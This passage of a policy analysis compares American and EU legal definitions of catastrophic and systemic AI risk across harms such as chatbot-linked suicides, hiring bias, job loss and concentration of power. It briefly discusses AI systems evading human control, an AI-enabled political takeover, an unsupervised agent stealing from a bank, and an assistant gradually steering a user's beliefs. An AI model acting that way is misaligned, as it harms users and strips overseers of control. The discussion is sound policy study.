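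The EU's Digital Services Act fills part of the gap by requiring the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. American law is patchier. Federal rules restrict AI voices in automated calls, and many states have passed laws on election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck down two of California's in August 2025. Such laws also do little about a chatbot that misleads voters in private conversations, where there is no fake recording to find.

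### Discriminatory hiring

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's screening software rejected him. Workday denies discriminating. A federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 as well.

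The American definition does not cover the kinds of harm that biased hiring causes. In the EU, biased hiring could be a systemic risk if the bias came from a widely used model and was specific to that model's advanced capabilities, which a provider might dispute.

Discrimination law covers such cases in both places, but an applicant has to suspect bias before suing, and a rejection email seldom gives a reason. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems should help, because they require the makers of hiring tools to manage risks and check their data before selling them. However, the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick says that systems on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. A vendor that starts selling a tool in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt as long as it makes no substantial changes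 to the design, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The delay weakens an argument that the Code's chairs made in March 2025. They moved discrimination to the optional list partly because other parts of the AI Act, then due to apply in August 2026, would address it better. The Omnibus does give more companies a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but it doesn't require them to check for bias.

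### Widespread job loss

Evidence of AI's effect on employment is still mixed. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues followed an international scientific report in classing large-scale labor market effects as a risk with unclear but growing evidence. They left AI's effects on work out of their own report for California.

Losing a job is neither an injury nor damage to property, so the American definition does not cover it. The EU's definition is a more plausible fit. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions economic security, and the objection about older models is weaker here, since replacing skilled workers probably requires advanced capabilities.

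Attributing mass unemployment to any one model is the harder problem. Under the Code, signatories assess risks "stemming from the model", but the job losses would result from decisions by thousands of employers using models from several companies. Each provider could say, perhaps correctly, that withdrawing its own model would save few jobs.

Under existing employment law, American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and European employers must consult workers' representatives. Neither rule applies to the developer of the model that replaced the staff. Whether developers should face a similar rule is a question of economic policy as much as safety, because replacing labor with machines is legal and has often made societies richer.

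### Concentration of power

Control over AI could give a few people too much economic or political power. On the economic side, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) argues that a few well-resourced companies drive the development of general-purpose AI, which could centralize power and make people's ideas more uniform. Competition law is the main check on this economic power. For example, an American judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 barred it from exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini AI app.

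In the political version, a leader uses AI systems in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. No documented case exists. A takeover could meet the American definition if models killed more than 50 people without human oversight, but a bloodless takeover would not. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, which might include some early steps toward a takeover, such as replacing large parts of a government agency with AI agents.

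The Code lists concentration of power among its examples, so signatories must at least consider it. Competition law doesn't prevent the concentration of political power. Constitutions prohibit seizing power, but they rely on courts and officials that a successful takeover would sideline.

| Harm | American "catastrophic risk" | EU "systemic risk" | Main other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides linked to chatbots | No | Possibly; older chatbots may pose the same risk | Negligence and product liability; California's companion chatbot law |
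| Sexual deepfakes | No | Possibly; small models can make them too | EU ban since 2 December 2026; US law against publishing them |
| Election manipulation | No | Yes, for large-scale manipulation by advanced models; signatories must always assess it | EU platform law; US rules on automated calls and some state election laws |
| Discriminatory hiring | No | Possibly, if widespread and specific to advanced models | Discrimination law; EU high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 |
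| Widespread job loss | No | Possibly, but hard to attribute to one model | Rules on layoffs, which bind employers |
| Concentration of power | Only if it involves a listed event | Possibly; the Code gives it as an example | Competition law; constitutional law |

### Gaps in the EU's own definition

Most of the uncertain answers in the EU column come from the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, since ordinary models can already produce sexual images, biased rankings and harmful conversations. On the strict reading, providers of advanced models can leave these harms out of their assessments, and the Act doesn't require providers of ordinary models to assess systemic risk, so nobody has to assess them.

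The requirement that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the EU market can exclude severe local harm. Suppose a model gives wrong medical doses in a regional language for which it had little training data, and five people die. Recital 110 refers to chain reactions that could affect "an entire community", so a small population does not rule out a systemic risk. But a provider could reasonably conclude that five deaths in one region have no significant effect on a market of 450 million people. The deaths could still be serious incidents, which the provider might have to report even though it had no duty to assess the risk in advance.

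The definition also fits poorly when many models together cause a harm, such as job loss. The Code directs signatories to consider a model's interactions with other AI systems, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for estimating the combined effect. The AI Office would be the natural body to make that estimate, since it receives reports from all the signatories.

### Dangerous models below the computing thresholds

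Both systems can miss a dangerous model because its training used too little computing power. In SB 53's findings (quoted from AGORA's database), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law. For now, SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

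That future may arrive quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 x 10^25 in two years, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one, and would fall below both a year later. Training a small model on a large one's outputs can reduce the computing power needed even faster.

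Bommasani and colleagues advised California against using training compute alone and suggested that it might work best as a first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. They also cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company, because small firms can build influential models, as DeepSeek had done. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

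The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to candidates. But some of the evidence for designation, such as the number of business users, exists only after release. If the developer has published the weights by then, the Commission cannot recall the copies.

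### The case for a narrow definition

The main practical argument for a narrow definition is that companies can test for the dangers on a short list. A developer can measure whether its model finds software flaws or corrects mistakes in a laboratory protocol, but it can't run a comparable test of whether the model will weaken democracy over ten years. The American sponsors seem to have had testable dangers in mind. SB 53's findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Representative Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support federal legislation.

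But testability doesn't separate the harms on the American list from those outside it. A company can test for hiring bias by submitting the same résumé under different names thousands of times. Testing whether a model would evade human control is much harder, and OpenAI still calls the tiers it uses to assess loss of control exploratory. If testability were the criterion, there would be a stronger case for including discrimination than loss of control.

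A short list should also make a company's duties clearer. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that incident reporting start with "a tightly defined set of harms", because reporting systems in other fields had collected so many minor events that regulators struggled to find the important ones. They recommended this only for reporting, not for risk assessment. They also recommended regular reviews and suggested that agencies might get the power to widen the criteria. California started with a narrow set of harms but gave no agency the power to widen it. A clear list of harms also doesn't guarantee that companies will publish useful documents. Bullock, who approves of SB 53's light touch, says that xAI complies with it by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms.

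Supporters of a narrow law can also argue that it should concentrate on irreversible harm. A rejected applicant can sue and a legislature can correct a bad rule, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. Supporters can give the same reason when critics object that such disasters are speculative, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict the extensive harm a nuclear weapon would cause without seeing one explode.

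This seems to be the strongest reason for giving catastrophes special treatment, but the American definition follows it only loosely. The definition covers an unsupervised agent's theft of $1.1 billion from a bank, even though the bank could recover the money or absorb the loss, and leaves out a bloodless seizure of power that might last for decades.

The last argument is that other laws can deal with the remaining harms. Bommasani and colleagues note that regulators may not need AI-specific powers to address many AI risks, and recommend reviewing existing powers to find the gaps. The nudification ban supports a version of this argument. Once legislators had identified a specific harm, they could prohibit it directly, and that prohibition is much easier to apply than a rule that depends on the disputed meaning of "systemic".

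The strength of this argument depends on whether the other laws exist and survive. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and federal preemption could displace some of the relevant laws in the United States. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock thought that a court would probably not limit this to the three frontier laws, and that many of the draft's opponents, including child safety advocates, would probably drop their opposition if the draft clearly applied only to those three.

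A narrow federal definition could protect state laws on other harms. If Congress preempted only state rules about "catastrophic risk", states could still regulate every harm the term leaves out. A federal statute with a wider definition but the same light duties might override stronger state laws on chatbots or discrimination. People who want those harms regulated should therefore check the preemption clause before asking Congress for a wider definition.

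### The case for a wide definition

People are already suffering many of the harms that the American definition leaves out. The international scientific report that Bommasani and colleagues used in 2025 found clear evidence of harm from scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was less clear but growing. SB 53 concentrates almost entirely on these risks with weaker evidence. The law firm Goodwin describes this as a focus on catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

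The evidence on hacking has become much stronger since then, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed, so the contrast is now less sharp. A defender of SB 53 could also reply that legislators and courts have had time to develop remedies for established harms. This is a fair description of discrimination law, but less so of chatbots, where courts are still considering the first cases.

Civil-society groups in Europe have pressed for more attention to rights since before the AI Act passed. They objected to the Act's origins as a product-safety law, according to Gstrein and colleagues, and during 2023 the European Parliament tried to move the text toward fundamental rights. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted. The compromise mainly emphasized product safety, and the later dispute over discrimination in the Code continued the same argument.

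California's working group received more than 60 comments on the draft of its 2025 report, at least a quarter of them from civil society. Some commenters wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and others wanted more attention to its effects on work. The group treated both requests as outside its remit. It published only a summary of the comments, without names, so readers cannot tell from it which groups wanted what.

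One can also agree that frontier laws should focus on catastrophe but argue that not every catastrophe begins with one large event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" path, on which a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative path, smaller harms reinforce each other and weaken the systems a society needs to recover from shocks, such as trusted news, stable markets and working institutions. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

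Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely, and years of deepfakes have destroyed trust in the media. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments can't coordinate a response because few people believe what they are told. The American definition would cover the cyberattack if nobody supervised it, but not the unemployment, surveillance and deception that made the blackouts escalate into a collapse.

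Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid global spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The example supports only half of her claim, because the pandemic showed how quickly a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years.

She also considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, using early warning signs and simulations. This is reasonable as a research program but a problem for a legal definition, because she leaves open how to locate the point beyond which a society could no longer recover. Until someone can locate that point, a developer can't reasonably assess how close its model brings a society to it.

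Harm can also accumulate through one person's use of a chatbot. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a test that grades single answers would not detect a problem. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and makes the alternatives harder to consider.

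They give three reasons why such harms get less attention than catastrophes:

- There is no dramatic event to notice.
- The cause is hard to establish. A lonely person may use a chatbot more because of the loneliness, become lonelier because of the chatbot, or both.
- Measurement takes longer and involves more choices, such as which outcome to track and for how long.

The strongest objection to simply adding up the deaths linked to a chatbot is that the total doesn't show how many the chatbot caused. Among a billion users, many thousands would die by suicide each year even without the product, and it may also have helped others stay alive. A regulator could learn little from a fixed threshold of 50 deaths without a comparison group. Li and colleagues present the user described above as hypothetical, cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness, and do not claim that gradual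 harms are as severe as existential ones. They conclude that companies should study how people change over months of use, which large developers could do with data they already hold, subject to privacy rules.

### Whether every duty needs the same definition

The work on accumulative risk doesn't clearly support putting every harm into one definition. Kasirzadeh recommends controlling decisive risks centrally, under a regime comparable to the one for nuclear weapons, and monitoring accumulative risks through a network of sector-specific bodies that share data. A narrow frontier law could provide the central control. The American states have passed laws of this kind, with much lighter duties, but have no network that combines information about smaller harms.

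A law can also use a narrow definition for some duties and a wider one for others. Deciding whether to release a model requires thresholds that a company can apply, which favors a short list of dangers. Reporting what happens after release requires no prediction, so the list can be longer. EU law already does this to some extent, because one death can count as a serious incident even if the danger behind it was not a systemic risk.

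California could similarly require developers with very large numbers of users to report suicides and other serious harms they learn of, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. For harms from widespread use, Bommasani and colleagues suggest thresholds based on a model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. Such thresholds would also cover popular models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

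The obvious drawback is the number of reports. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could lead to thousands of reports a year, many of them about events it did not cause. California's Office of Emergency Services also has no special expertise in mental health or hiring. The state could start by collecting yearly totals, then ask for details where the numbers looked unusual. It could also follow the working group's advice to share reports with agencies that have relevant expertise, sending evidence of biased hiring to the state's civil rights regulator and evidence about suicides to its public health department.
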